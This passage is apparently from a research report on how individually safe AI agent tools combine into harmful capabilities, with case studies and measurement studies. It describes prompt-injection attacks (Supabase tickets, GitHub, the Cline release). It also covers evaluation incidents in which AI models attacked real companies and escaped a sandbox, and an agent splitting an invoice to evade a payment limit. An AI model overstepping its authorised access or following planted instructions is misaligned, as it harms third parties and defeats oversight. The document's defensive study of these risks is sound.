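Joint rules seem to be common in agents' work. In the earlier paper, Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of the steps and tool calls in a task) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. Of these, 42.6 per cent contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needed two or more other capabilities at once. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench.

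An automatic procedure identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but the procedure could still have counted too many or too few dependencies. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks but had no results from them when the paper appeared.

A joint dependency can be harmless. For example, an agent that books a flight has to combine a flight number with a passenger's name, which is what its user wants. Spera examined how the parts of a task fit together, but not whether the result would harm anyone, so the figure of 42.6 per cent does not measure the share of agents that are unsafe. Measuring that share requires experiments in which some outcomes are forbidden.

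Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has filed for a patent, so may have a commercial interest in the method. This hardly affects the proof, which a reader can check in a minute, but it is more of a reason to be cautious about the benchmark figures, which depend on one author's way of identifying dependencies.

Applying the theorem to a real agent is difficult in practice because people have to write down the rules and the forbidden outcomes. The manufacturer's five rules cover attacks that arrive by email but leave out honest mistakes. An agent with only tools B and E could look up the wrong contract and send it to the wrong supplier. If the reviewers add a rule for this, the pair {B, E} becomes unsafe and the number of unsafe sets rises from 7 to 11. Removing tool A would no longer be enough, because the remaining tools include B and E.

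A missing rule can therefore make an unsafe set look safe. Rules that are too broad have the opposite effect. The model treats unlikely steps the same as likely ones, so reviewers who list every conceivable accident may reject every useful agent. The rules also record whether an agent can do something but not how often, so reviewers who worry about many small payments adding up would have to list that total as a separate forbidden outcome.

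### Older research on connected systems

Computer security researchers knew about this problem long before companies connected language models to tools. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* calls it "the composition problem" and describes it as arguably the central issue for any organisation that provides information security. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied it in computers that hold both secret and public information, where people with access only to the public information must learn nothing about the rest.

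*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, uses two machines to illustrate the problem. Each machine counts the secret messages it receives and sends. After a public "stop" signal, it publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. A spy who hears "odd" learns nothing about the secret messages people have sent to the machine, because the machine can also send its own secret messages, which may have changed the count.

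Now suppose an engineer connects the machines so that each receives the secret messages the other sends. Both machines count these shared messages, so their counts can differ only if a secret message came from somewhere else. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", the spy knows that at least one secret message arrived from outside. The pair therefore leaks information that neither machine leaked when it ran alone. This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

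*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a remedy, a stricter property called restrictiveness. If each system has this property, the systems still have it when connected. Among other things, a restrictive machine must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. The machine that receives the "stop" signal fails this requirement, because one more secret message before the signal changes its announcement.

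Later researchers found more properties of both kinds. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, classified some that survive any connection and others that survive only if engineers limit how the parts connect. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two systems can each satisfy a security condition that programming tools such as JSFlow and Jif enforce, and still be insecure when they run together.

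Like Spera's theorem, these results show that a property can hold for each part of a system and still fail for the whole. The proofs differ because these results concern what an outsider can infer from a system, while Spera's theorem concerns what an agent can bring about.

Safety engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety is "a system property, not a component property". *System safety engineering* (2014), which discusses the book, describes her view that technical failures rarely come from one broken component and more often from unintended interactions among several. Her claim is broader than Spera's, because her systems include staff, managers and procedures as well as machines. It is also a judgement drawn from engineering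 experience, so nobody can check it as they would a proof.

Leveson, in *Safety-III*, uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. A gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is just as reliable but not safe when fired in a crowded mall. She adds that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability.

The manufacturer's payment tool, tool D, is reliable in this sense. Once tool C has put a fraudster's account number in a supplier's record, tool D will send $10,000 to that account as reliably as it would to any other account.

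## How does an agent turn combined permissions into harm?

Tool D pays a fraudster only after something has called tool C with the fraudster's account number. A conventional accounting program with all five of the manufacturer's permissions would use them in that order only if a programmer had written code that let an incoming email change a bank account number. An agent's model might use them in that order during any job, depending on what it reads.

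### One context for everything the agent reads

A model's context is the text it is working from. During a single job, the payables agent's context might contain the company's instructions, a question from the finance team, a confidential contract and an email from a stranger. The integrator can label each passage with its source, but the labels are only more text, and the model may disregard them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

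The software that runs the model's tool calls can check that each request has the right format, and the tool can check the credential, but neither normally has information about why the model made the request. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details because a fraudster asked it to, tool C receives the same valid request as it would after a genuine change of bank, and logs it as an authorised edit.

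For some jobs, it is hard to say what counts as a planted instruction. When a real supplier changes banks, it will email the company, and the agent should then update the record. A fraudster can send the same email without hiding anything in it. A model that ignored every hidden command might still act on this message, so the company would need another way to confirm who sent it, such as calling the supplier.

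Researchers still find agents that follow planted instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days by exploiting the same flaw. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. In August, the security company Zenity Labs showed that AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were vulnerable to prompt injection, according to the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). These were researchers' demonstrations, so they are good evidence that the weakness persists but weak evidence of how often criminals use it.

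### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers knew that a program could misuse its own permissions on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and they could name a file where the compiler would put notes for finding errors. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used, and it had permission to write in its own home directory so that it could save them.

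Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the notes there. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the code for writing notes was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A test of the compiler before the change would have passed, and so would a narrow check of the new permission, because the compiler saved its statistics properly. The problem was that the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

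The payables agent similarly has the company's authority to edit bank details, but handles requests from suppliers who have no such authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, applies Hardy's story to AI agents and recommends his remedy. Hardy wanted programs to receive each file together with the permission to use it. The compiler would then write a customer's notes using only that customer's permission, and the request to overwrite the billing file would fail.

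This remedy is harder to apply to an agent. A programmer could read the compiler's code and see which files it wrote for the customer and which for Tymshare. In the payables agent, a supplier's email and the company's instructions both influence the model's next call, and no line of code records which of them prompted that call.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's essay describes the combination that lets an outsider steal information through an agent. He calls it the lethal trifecta, and it has three parts:

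- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally.

The manufacturer's agent gets these from tools B, A and E, the same minimal unsafe set that led to the leak of contract terms under the reviewers' rules. Willison's version is easier to use because a buyer can look for the three parts without writing any rules. However, an agent can communicate externally without email. It can pass information to whoever runs a website by loading an image from the site or offering its user a link to click.

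A single product can contain the whole trifecta. Willison's example is the official AI agent connector for GitHub, a website where developers store and share code in project folders called repositories. The connector could read public messages from strangers, open private repositories, and propose code changes that carried private information out. So a company can't make itself safe just by limiting the number of products it connects.

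Willison lists many leaks of this kind that researchers have found in commercial AI products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. But when a company combines tools from several vendors, no vendor controls the combination, so the company has to find and close the route itself. Willison is also suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker who fails once can usually reword the message and try again.

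The trifecta leaves out some kinds of harm. The payment fraud needs tools A, C and D, but the agent can commit it without reading anything confidential or sending a message. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, covers more of these cases by treating changes to systems the same way as outward communication.

### How harm can start

Harm from a dangerous set of tools can begin in at least three ways, which the payables agent can illustrate:

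- An outsider plants an instruction. A stranger's email tells the agent to send over a competitor's contract, and the agent does.
- The agent makes an honest mistake. A supplier asks about its discount, and the agent attaches another supplier's contract to the reply.
- The model pursues its task too far. A manager tells the agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice is for $14,000, which is above tool D's limit, so the agent emails the supplier and asks for two invoices of $7,000 instead.

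In the last example, every call follows its tool's rules. Tool E sends an ordinary email, tool A reads the reply, and tool D makes two payments below $10,000 for two different invoices. The finance staff never see a payment they should have reviewed. A filter for planted instructions wouldn't help, because there is no attacker.

### Planted instructions at Supabase and Cline

Supabase sells a database service to software developers. In 2025, a team at the firm General Analysis showed how an agent could leak a Supabase customer's private data. In Willison's summary, a developer asks the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reaches the database through Supabase's connector. Members of the public wrote the tickets, and one ticket contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them and copies private records into that ticket,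 where the person who wrote it can read them.

The parts of this system worked as designed. The support form stored what the customer typed, and the connector ran valid queries. The database has row-level security, which limits the rows of a table each user may see. A tester who logged in as a customer would have found that these limits worked. But the assistant used a credential with a more powerful role that row-level security doesn't restrict. The harm came from combining that credential with the ability to read text from strangers and write where strangers could see it.

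Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that nobody had reported a real leak of customer data through the connector, so this case was a demonstration. It also pointed out that most editors ask the developer to approve each tool call, but warned that people tire of checking.

The reply shows that testing some of the parts together may not be enough either. Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to obey commands in those results. It had also tested this protection against the attack on weaker models, which are easier to fool. The warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

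Supabase now recommends a read-only setting by default and lets developers switch off groups of tools. The read-only setting stops the agent from copying private records into a ticket, but the agent can still read both the tickets and the private records. If a developer added another company's email tool, the agent would have a new way to send those records out. Supabase also advises developers never to connect an agent directly to live customer data.

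A similar weakness appeared at GitHub a year later, also in a demonstration. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* describes how the security firm Noma Labs got GitHub's own agent to read a private repository and post the contents publicly. The researchers needed only a politely worded public message, and they say no change to the code can fully fix the problem.

The Cline case led to a real unauthorised software release. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to triage issues, the public messages in which users report problems. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands while handling it.

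Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the triage job had limited permissions on GitHub. Willison notes that it could not access the credentials Cline used to publish new versions, which seemed to limit the harm a planted instruction could do. But the triage job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache is a store of files that saves automated jobs from downloading the same software repeatedly. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could leave altered files in the cache. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker would get its publishing credentials.

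| Part | What a separate review could find |
|---|---|
| Triage job | Can read the code and reply to issues; cannot publish a release |
| Shared cache | Stores and returns files for the project's automated jobs, as GitHub intended |
| Nightly release job | Can publish a release; does not read messages from strangers |

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness and tested part of it on a copy of the project (*Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, 2026). He says that each technique was already well known and that the danger lay in "how they compose". The nightly credentials could also publish the main version of Cline, because two of the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product. The test release therefore needed no less protection than the main one.

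Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

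The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, without the user's consent. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the incident's severity as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and Cline's own program was unchanged. An intruder with the same credential could have published something much more harmful.

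The case is mixed evidence on whether component tests are enough. A careful review of the triage agent alone should have found a fault, since an agent that sorts messages from strangers doesn't need to run arbitrary commands. Khan recommended removing that ability. The February release also depended on an ordinary error, the deletion of the wrong credential. But a reviewer who looked only at the triage job would have badly underestimated the consequences, because the job's own permissions didn't allow it to publish software.

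It is also uncertain whether the intruder came in through the triage agent. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path but says the evidence is unclear, and *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database says only that the intruder "reportedly" exploited it.

### Honest mistakes with a secret key and with screenshots

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) of Brown University describe a leak that needs no attacker. A user asks an agent to start a new software project by copying a configuration file from an older one. The file contains a private key that gives access to another service. The user then asks the agent to publish the whole project on GitHub. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes it with another, exposing the key to anyone who looks.

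The Brown researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. They don't say how often it happened, and a newer model might notice the key more reliably. Still, the example is useful because both tools worked correctly and both requests were reasonable. A test of the copying tool would check that the new file matched the old one, so the tool would have failed if it had left out the key.

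A fixed rule, such as blocking the agent's network access, could prevent the leak. But the agent couldn't then publish anything, and Adam and colleagues expect users would soon switch the rule off. Publishing code is safe for one project and harmful for another, so the right decision depends on what the agent copied earlier.

A larger case came to light in September 2026. Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that AI coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, the images included billing records and unreleased products.

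The developers had asked their agents to change some software and attach screenshots for colleagues to review. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a private review, but not images. A person could drag the image into a web browser instead. The agents worked in a text-only terminal, so they created new public repositories, put the screenshots there, and added links to the private review. The developers saw the images they had asked for and continued working.

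Every part again worked as intended. The private review stayed private, the command-line program posted text correctly, and GitHub created a public repository when an authorised user's agent requested one. The harm came from combining access to internal screens with permission to publish. Either permission would have passed a component test. The missing image feature gave the agents a reason to use both. Adding it would remove that reason but leave the permissions in place.

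The companies' security checks had a similar gap. Heaton reports that 93 per cent of the cases involved repositories under employees' personal accounts, while many companies scan only the repositories under the company's name. Scanners that look for leaked passwords also miss anything inside a picture, because they read only text.

None of these leaks involved a message from a stranger, so a company that protected its agents from all untrusted content would still have been vulnerable to them.

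Glow sells security software, so it benefits from attention to the problem, and the count relies on its own judgement of which images came from agents. But it found the images on public pages and reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory. PixelLeak is therefore stronger evidence than the Brown example that ordinary permissions can combine to cause harm at work. The exposure was real, although Heaton says nothing was stolen.

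Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which an AI agent did damage without an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how many of those cases involved combined permissions, and Cyera sells security products.

### Models that went too far in Anthropic's tests

Some of the best-documented cases of a model pursuing its task too far come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers, using exercises in which it has to find a secret hidden on another machine. An outside partner built the exercises described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

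The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not list which systems they could attack. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it normally adds for the public, to measure what they could do. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

Anthropic first found three incidents, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. All four involved unauthorised access to real organisations' systems:

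- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
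- An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January 2026, after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Several choices that could be reasonable separately did harm in combination. Instructing a model to attack and removing its safeguards are both acceptable in a sealed simulation, and an internet connection is normal for most agents. With all three, the models could attack real companies and nothing stopped them.

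But the internet connection was also an ordinary fault, because both companies had intended the machines to be offline. A component test that checked whether those machines could reach an outside website would have revealed the problem. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of the connections could have exposed the fault sooner, and that isolating the machines would have prevented the incidents. The case is therefore poor evidence that individually safe parts can be unsafe when combined.

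This case is better evidence about the limits of testing a model. The models had passed Anthropic's tests, then behaved differently in a setting that nobody had planned. Anthropic said in September that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

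Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it mostly blamed its test setup, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation. It also described the models as reckless, meaning they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

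Experiments supported the new explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation before they acted.

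A company with a payables agent probably won't see the same behaviour. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything, and its public products have safeguards that the tests lacked. A milder version is a more realistic concern, such as an agent splitting an invoice to avoid a payment limit.

### When one faulty part is enough

A good test of one part would have caught some well-known incidents that look like failures of a combination. Willison describes a demonstration against Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. Salesforce let its interface load images only from a list of web addresses, partly to stop data from leaking. One address on the list belonged to a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers registered the domain and showed that an agent could send them information about sales prospects.

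The agent's permissions also mattered, because this worked only if the agent had access to private data. But anyone who checked the list for expired domains would have found the fault without knowing anything about the agent. Salesforce corrected the list and then restricted the links its agent could produce.

A tool can also do something its description leaves out. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes files and also records the size of each file for its developer. If a company's code is confidential, even the file sizes might reveal too much. A reviewer who read the tool's code would see the problem, but some vendors keep their code private.

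OpenAI's incident of July 2026 differed from Anthropic's for a similar reason. Several OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. The vulnerability was a defect in one component, so a sufficiently thorough test of that component could have found it, but the testers would have had to find a flaw that its own developers had missed.

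## How often do safe parts combine into a real risk?

Incidents such as the Supabase demonstration prove that safe parts can combine into a harmful agent, but they don't show how often this happens, because people publish striking cases and seldom write about agents that ran for a year without trouble. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to count dangerous combinations. Most of them studied public collections of tools rather than agents inside companies.

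### Risky pairs in a public registry

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) counted risky pairs of skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that lets an agent do a new job such as managing a calendar. Users install skills one at a time, so each counts as a component here. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 skills on ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. They logged only 286 of the failures, and most of the ones they examined came from faults in their own download program.

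Their measuring system, SkillReact, includes a scanner that searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials or sending data over the network. The researchers also wrote ten forbidden patterns, each combining two or three capabilities. For example, an agent that can both read files and send data could leak the files.

The scanner flagged 869 skills that completed a pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25 per cent, the two skills together had every capability in at least one pattern.

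Many of these flags were wrong. The scanner could count "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses credentials. To estimate how many flags were right, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 hits, where a hit is one pair matching one pattern. Two language models labelled each hit, then a person examined the evidence and made the final decision. A hit was valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

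The person accepted 39 of the 200. After giving common patterns more weight, the final estimate is that 18.2 per cent of all hits are valid. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11.3 to 27.4 per cent (the 95 per cent interval).

| Figure | Share of what | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 22.25% | All 211,575 pairs | The scanner alone |
| 18.2% | The 78,878 hits | The human audit of 200 hits |
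| 4.05% | All 211,575 pairs | 18.2% of 22.25% |
| 6.78% | All 211,575 pairs | The estimated number of valid hits, if each belongs to a different pair |

One pair can match several patterns, so hits outnumber flagged pairs and it is hard to turn a share of hits into a share of pairs. The 4.05 per cent estimate assumes that all the hits on a pair are valid or invalid together. The share would reach 6.78 per cent if every valid hit belonged to a different pair, and could fall below 4.05 per cent if the valid hits cluster on a few pairs that each match several patterns.

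For a buyer, the best estimate of the share of pairs that are risky is 4.05 per cent, and a more cautious estimate is 6.78 per cent. The 22.25 per cent figure shouldn't be used as the rate of risk, because the auditor rejected about four in five of the sampled hits. The share the auditor confirmed, 18.2 per cent, is useful for planning a review, because it suggests that staff would have to read five or six hits to find one real risk.

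Even at a rate of 4 per cent, an agent with many tools can contain real risks, because it contains many pairs. Ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs. On average, the scanner would flag about ten of those pairs, and about two would be real risks. Companies don't choose tools at random, so the number for a particular agent could be very different. A company that knows its agent's tools should examine them rather than rely on a registry's average.

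The estimate also depends on one auditor, who saw the models' labels before deciding and never overruled them when the models agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues accept that they need a second auditor who doesn't see the labels.

The scanner's ten patterns also limit the result. It would probably flag the payables agent's tools B and E together, because B reads private records and E sends data out. But none of the patterns concerns payments, so the scanner would miss the fraud that needs A, C and D.

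*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same registry, used a language model to audit the 2,500 most downloaded skills. The model found 499 that could take part in a known kind of harmful combination, and the researchers drew 75,373 links between them. However, they linked any two skills that shared a kind of risk, even if neither could pass anything dangerous to the other, so the number of links is not a count of risky pairs.

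The share of skills flagged also depends on the auditing model. Of the 20 most popular skills, the model that Guo and colleagues used for the large audit flagged 10 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 45 per cent.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) adds that, in a collection of 4,000 public skills, harmless ones could already form harmful chains without anyone modifying them.

### What models did with the same skills

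A risky pair does harm only if the model uses it. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs that could together download a program, save it and run it. They put the text of both skills into the model's instructions and asked it directly to download and run a program. Three Claude models each had nine trials, with the same three pairs:

- Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for the whole chain in all nine.
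- Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused once.
- Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

Six models from other companies varied just as widely. Three complied fully in every trial, and one did so in only one of nine trials. These models had no tools, so the researchers judged their written replies rather than any action.

They then kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. The six models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 with the risky pair, and 12 with two unrelated skills. The risky pair therefore did not make the models more likely to comply.

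### Would a better-behaved model remove the problem?

One serious objection to worrying about combinations is that the model's disposition may matter more, and these results support it. With the same two skills, one model ran a program and another refused, and the models were most compliant with no skills. If so, a company could buy a better-behaved model and leave its tools as they are.

Wang and colleagues answer that the combination of permissions determines what an agent can reach, and the model determines what the agent does within those limits. The payables agent cannot release a payment without tool D, however badly its model behaves, but when it has all five tools, the company depends on the model to make the right choice every time.

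The experiment with different skills can't settle the dispute, because the researchers never removed a permission. The six models had no tools in any trial, so their replies showed only whether they were willing. In separate trials, the Claude models always had a command-line tool that was enough on its own to download and run programs, so the skills added little to what those models could do, though they changed what the models read.

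A better test gives models the same tools separately and then together. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this in 150 simulated cases. Each case had one skill that could find a target, such as a device or an access setting, and another that could act on it. Nine models attempted each case five times.

The agents did no harm when they had only the finding skill, and did harm in 1.4 per cent of trials on average when they had only the acting skill. The average rose to 33.6 per cent when they had both, although the request used ordinary language and didn't tell the model to combine the skills harmfully.

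Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it, which an agent with only the finding skill could not do. The result still shows how often models with both skills used them together in this way.

The models differed widely, as the middle column of the next table shows. The last column comes from a separate test in which an agent was asked to install a harmful skill after another skill had returned a favourable security review. Without that review, four of the five models tested never installed the harmful skill, and the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, installed it in 5.5 per cent of trials.

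| Model | Harm with both skills | Harmful installation after an approving review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested |

The middle column partly supports the objection. Replacing DeepSeek-V4 with Opus 4.5 would have removed this danger from all the simulated cases without changing any tools. But Opus 4.5 accepted every harmful installation that came with an approving review. Good behaviour with one kind of combination didn't carry over to another, so a buyer who relied on one test could choose a model that fails another.

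Upgrading to a newer model doesn't reliably reduce the risk either. GPT-5.5 did harm about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4 in the test with both skills. Developers have since released newer models, so these percentages are dated, and a buyer would need to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for the objection. The researchers connected three popular tools that together could fetch a web page, read a local file and send an email, and they planted instructions in the page. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted the instructions in all 75 trials. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in more than 70 per cent of theirs. The tools were the same throughout, so nearly all of the difference came from the choice of model.

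75 trials without a failure can't rule out a low failure rate. A model that failed in 4 per cent of trials would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 75. A supplier inbox may receive thousands of messages a year, and a fraudster can keep sending new ones. A better model would make each fraud attempt less likely to succeed, while removing a tool could make some outcomes impossible.

### Attacks that worked on open-source agents

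Scanners find combinations that might be dangerous. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) ran the combinations to see which ones were. They tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them, using GPT-5.1 as the model in each, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (83 per cent) needed several tools, and the other 63 needed only one.

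To confirm a vulnerability, the researchers had to run the agent and show that an attacker's input reached a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. For most kinds of vulnerability, they also had to observe an effect, for instance a database returning rows it should have withheld. Such a demonstration is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner's warning.

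In Wu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find a fix for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. All four tools work correctly, but a stranger's program is now running on the user's machine.

The researchers designed their search to find chains of tools, so the 83 per cent is not the share of all vulnerabilities that need several tools. They started from tools that contained a dangerous operation and worked backwards to other tools that could feed it. This kind of search would not look for many ordinary faults, such as a connector that stores passwords carelessly. A different search of the same 20 agents might therefore find a much larger share of single-tool faults.

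The share also depends on what counts as one vulnerability. Suppose five tools can each pass a stranger's text to the same command-running tool. A researcher could record five multi-tool vulnerabilities, but a developer could remove all five by restricting which commands the command-running tool accepts. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of fix. Strictly testing the last tool on its own might therefore have caught some of the 302 vulnerabilities, even though an attacker needed several tools to exploit them.

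The sample also doesn't closely match office work. It includes LangChain, a toolkit developers use to build agents, as well as finished applications. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attack came from a malicious user, and in the other 140 it came from outside content such as a web page. Those 140 are closer to the payables agent's situation, because its users are the company's own staff.

Zhao and colleagues checked 12,230 tools from 1,360 public connectors for the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, rather than starting from dangerous chains. They confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three. A reviewer who checked each tool for the whole trifecta would therefore have passed almost all of them, even though an agent could easily acquire it from three ordinary tools.

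They also built ten chains from popular tools and tried each ten times, with human approval switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials ended in a leak, and one chain accounted for eight of those. The chain that never leaked data joined tools with little in common, including one that creates folders in a music collection. Combinations of tools that people would naturally use together were easier to misuse.

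Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, attacked four complete agent products and reached a much higher rate. In a collection of 1,600 test cases, their attacks succeeded 93.9 per cent of the time on average when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tools' results, and 90.6 per cent when the attacker controlled only the messages. The results are a useful warning about whole agents, but the researchers didn't test the parts separately, so we can't tell how many failures came from a combination.

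### Oversharing in ordinary work

Agents can also combine tools harmfully when everyone involved is honest. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that send people more data than the user intended. In its main example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the complete transaction record and also sends the card number and security code.

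The researchers tested five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in a simulated environment with invented data. For each agent, they wrote five requests to lead it along each route from a tool that reads data to a tool that sends it to someone else. The agents overshared at least once on 759 of the 2,337 routes they completed, or 32.5 per cent. They overshared in 26.3 per cent of individual runs.

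The agents overshared more in the office setting, where the tools included email, messaging and notes. They did so on 44.2 per cent of routes and in 36.1 per cent of runs. Three language models voted on whether each piece of data was necessary. People checked the method's reports on a separate group of agents and confirmed 92 per cent of the reports.

Lin and colleagues ran all five agents on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Claude Code overshared in 11.7 per cent of runs and Codex in 33.6 per cent. Much of the difference must come from the software around the model, which controls, for example, how much of a retrieved record is kept. A company that compared only models would have missed this. The agents normally run on other models, so these rates may not apply to the products as sold.

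A component test could also help here. The researchers partly blame tools that return a whole record when the task needs two fields. A tester could require the reading tool to return only the requested fields, so the agent would have less to overshare. But the tester would need to know that the agent could also send email, because returning the whole record is harmless if nobody outside the company can receive it.

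This is the closest of these measurements to everyday business use, but it is still a simulation. Other research on business agents also relies on invented companies or tasks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes how companies typically give an agent one fixed set of tools for every job, so an agent that is only summarising a document may still be able to send data over the network. Its dataset is 600 made-up tasks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) places an agent in an invented company where it can read every system and change records without human review. Researchers can use such tests to compare agents under equal conditions, but not to measure how often agents fail in real companies.

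### How the measurements compare

| Study | Sample | Unit | Result | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 651 skills that passed alone | Pair of skills | About 4% risky | One auditor; pairs only |
| Guo and colleagues | 2,500 popular skills | Skill | 499 could join a harmful combination | A language model made the judgements |
| Xie and colleagues | 150 simulated cases, nine models | Trial | 33.6% harmful with both skills | Researchers chose skills that were dangerous together |
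| Wu and colleagues | 20 open-source agents | Confirmed vulnerability | 302 of 365 needed several tools | The search was built to find chains |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ten chains of popular tools | Trial | 36 of 100 leaked data | No human approval |
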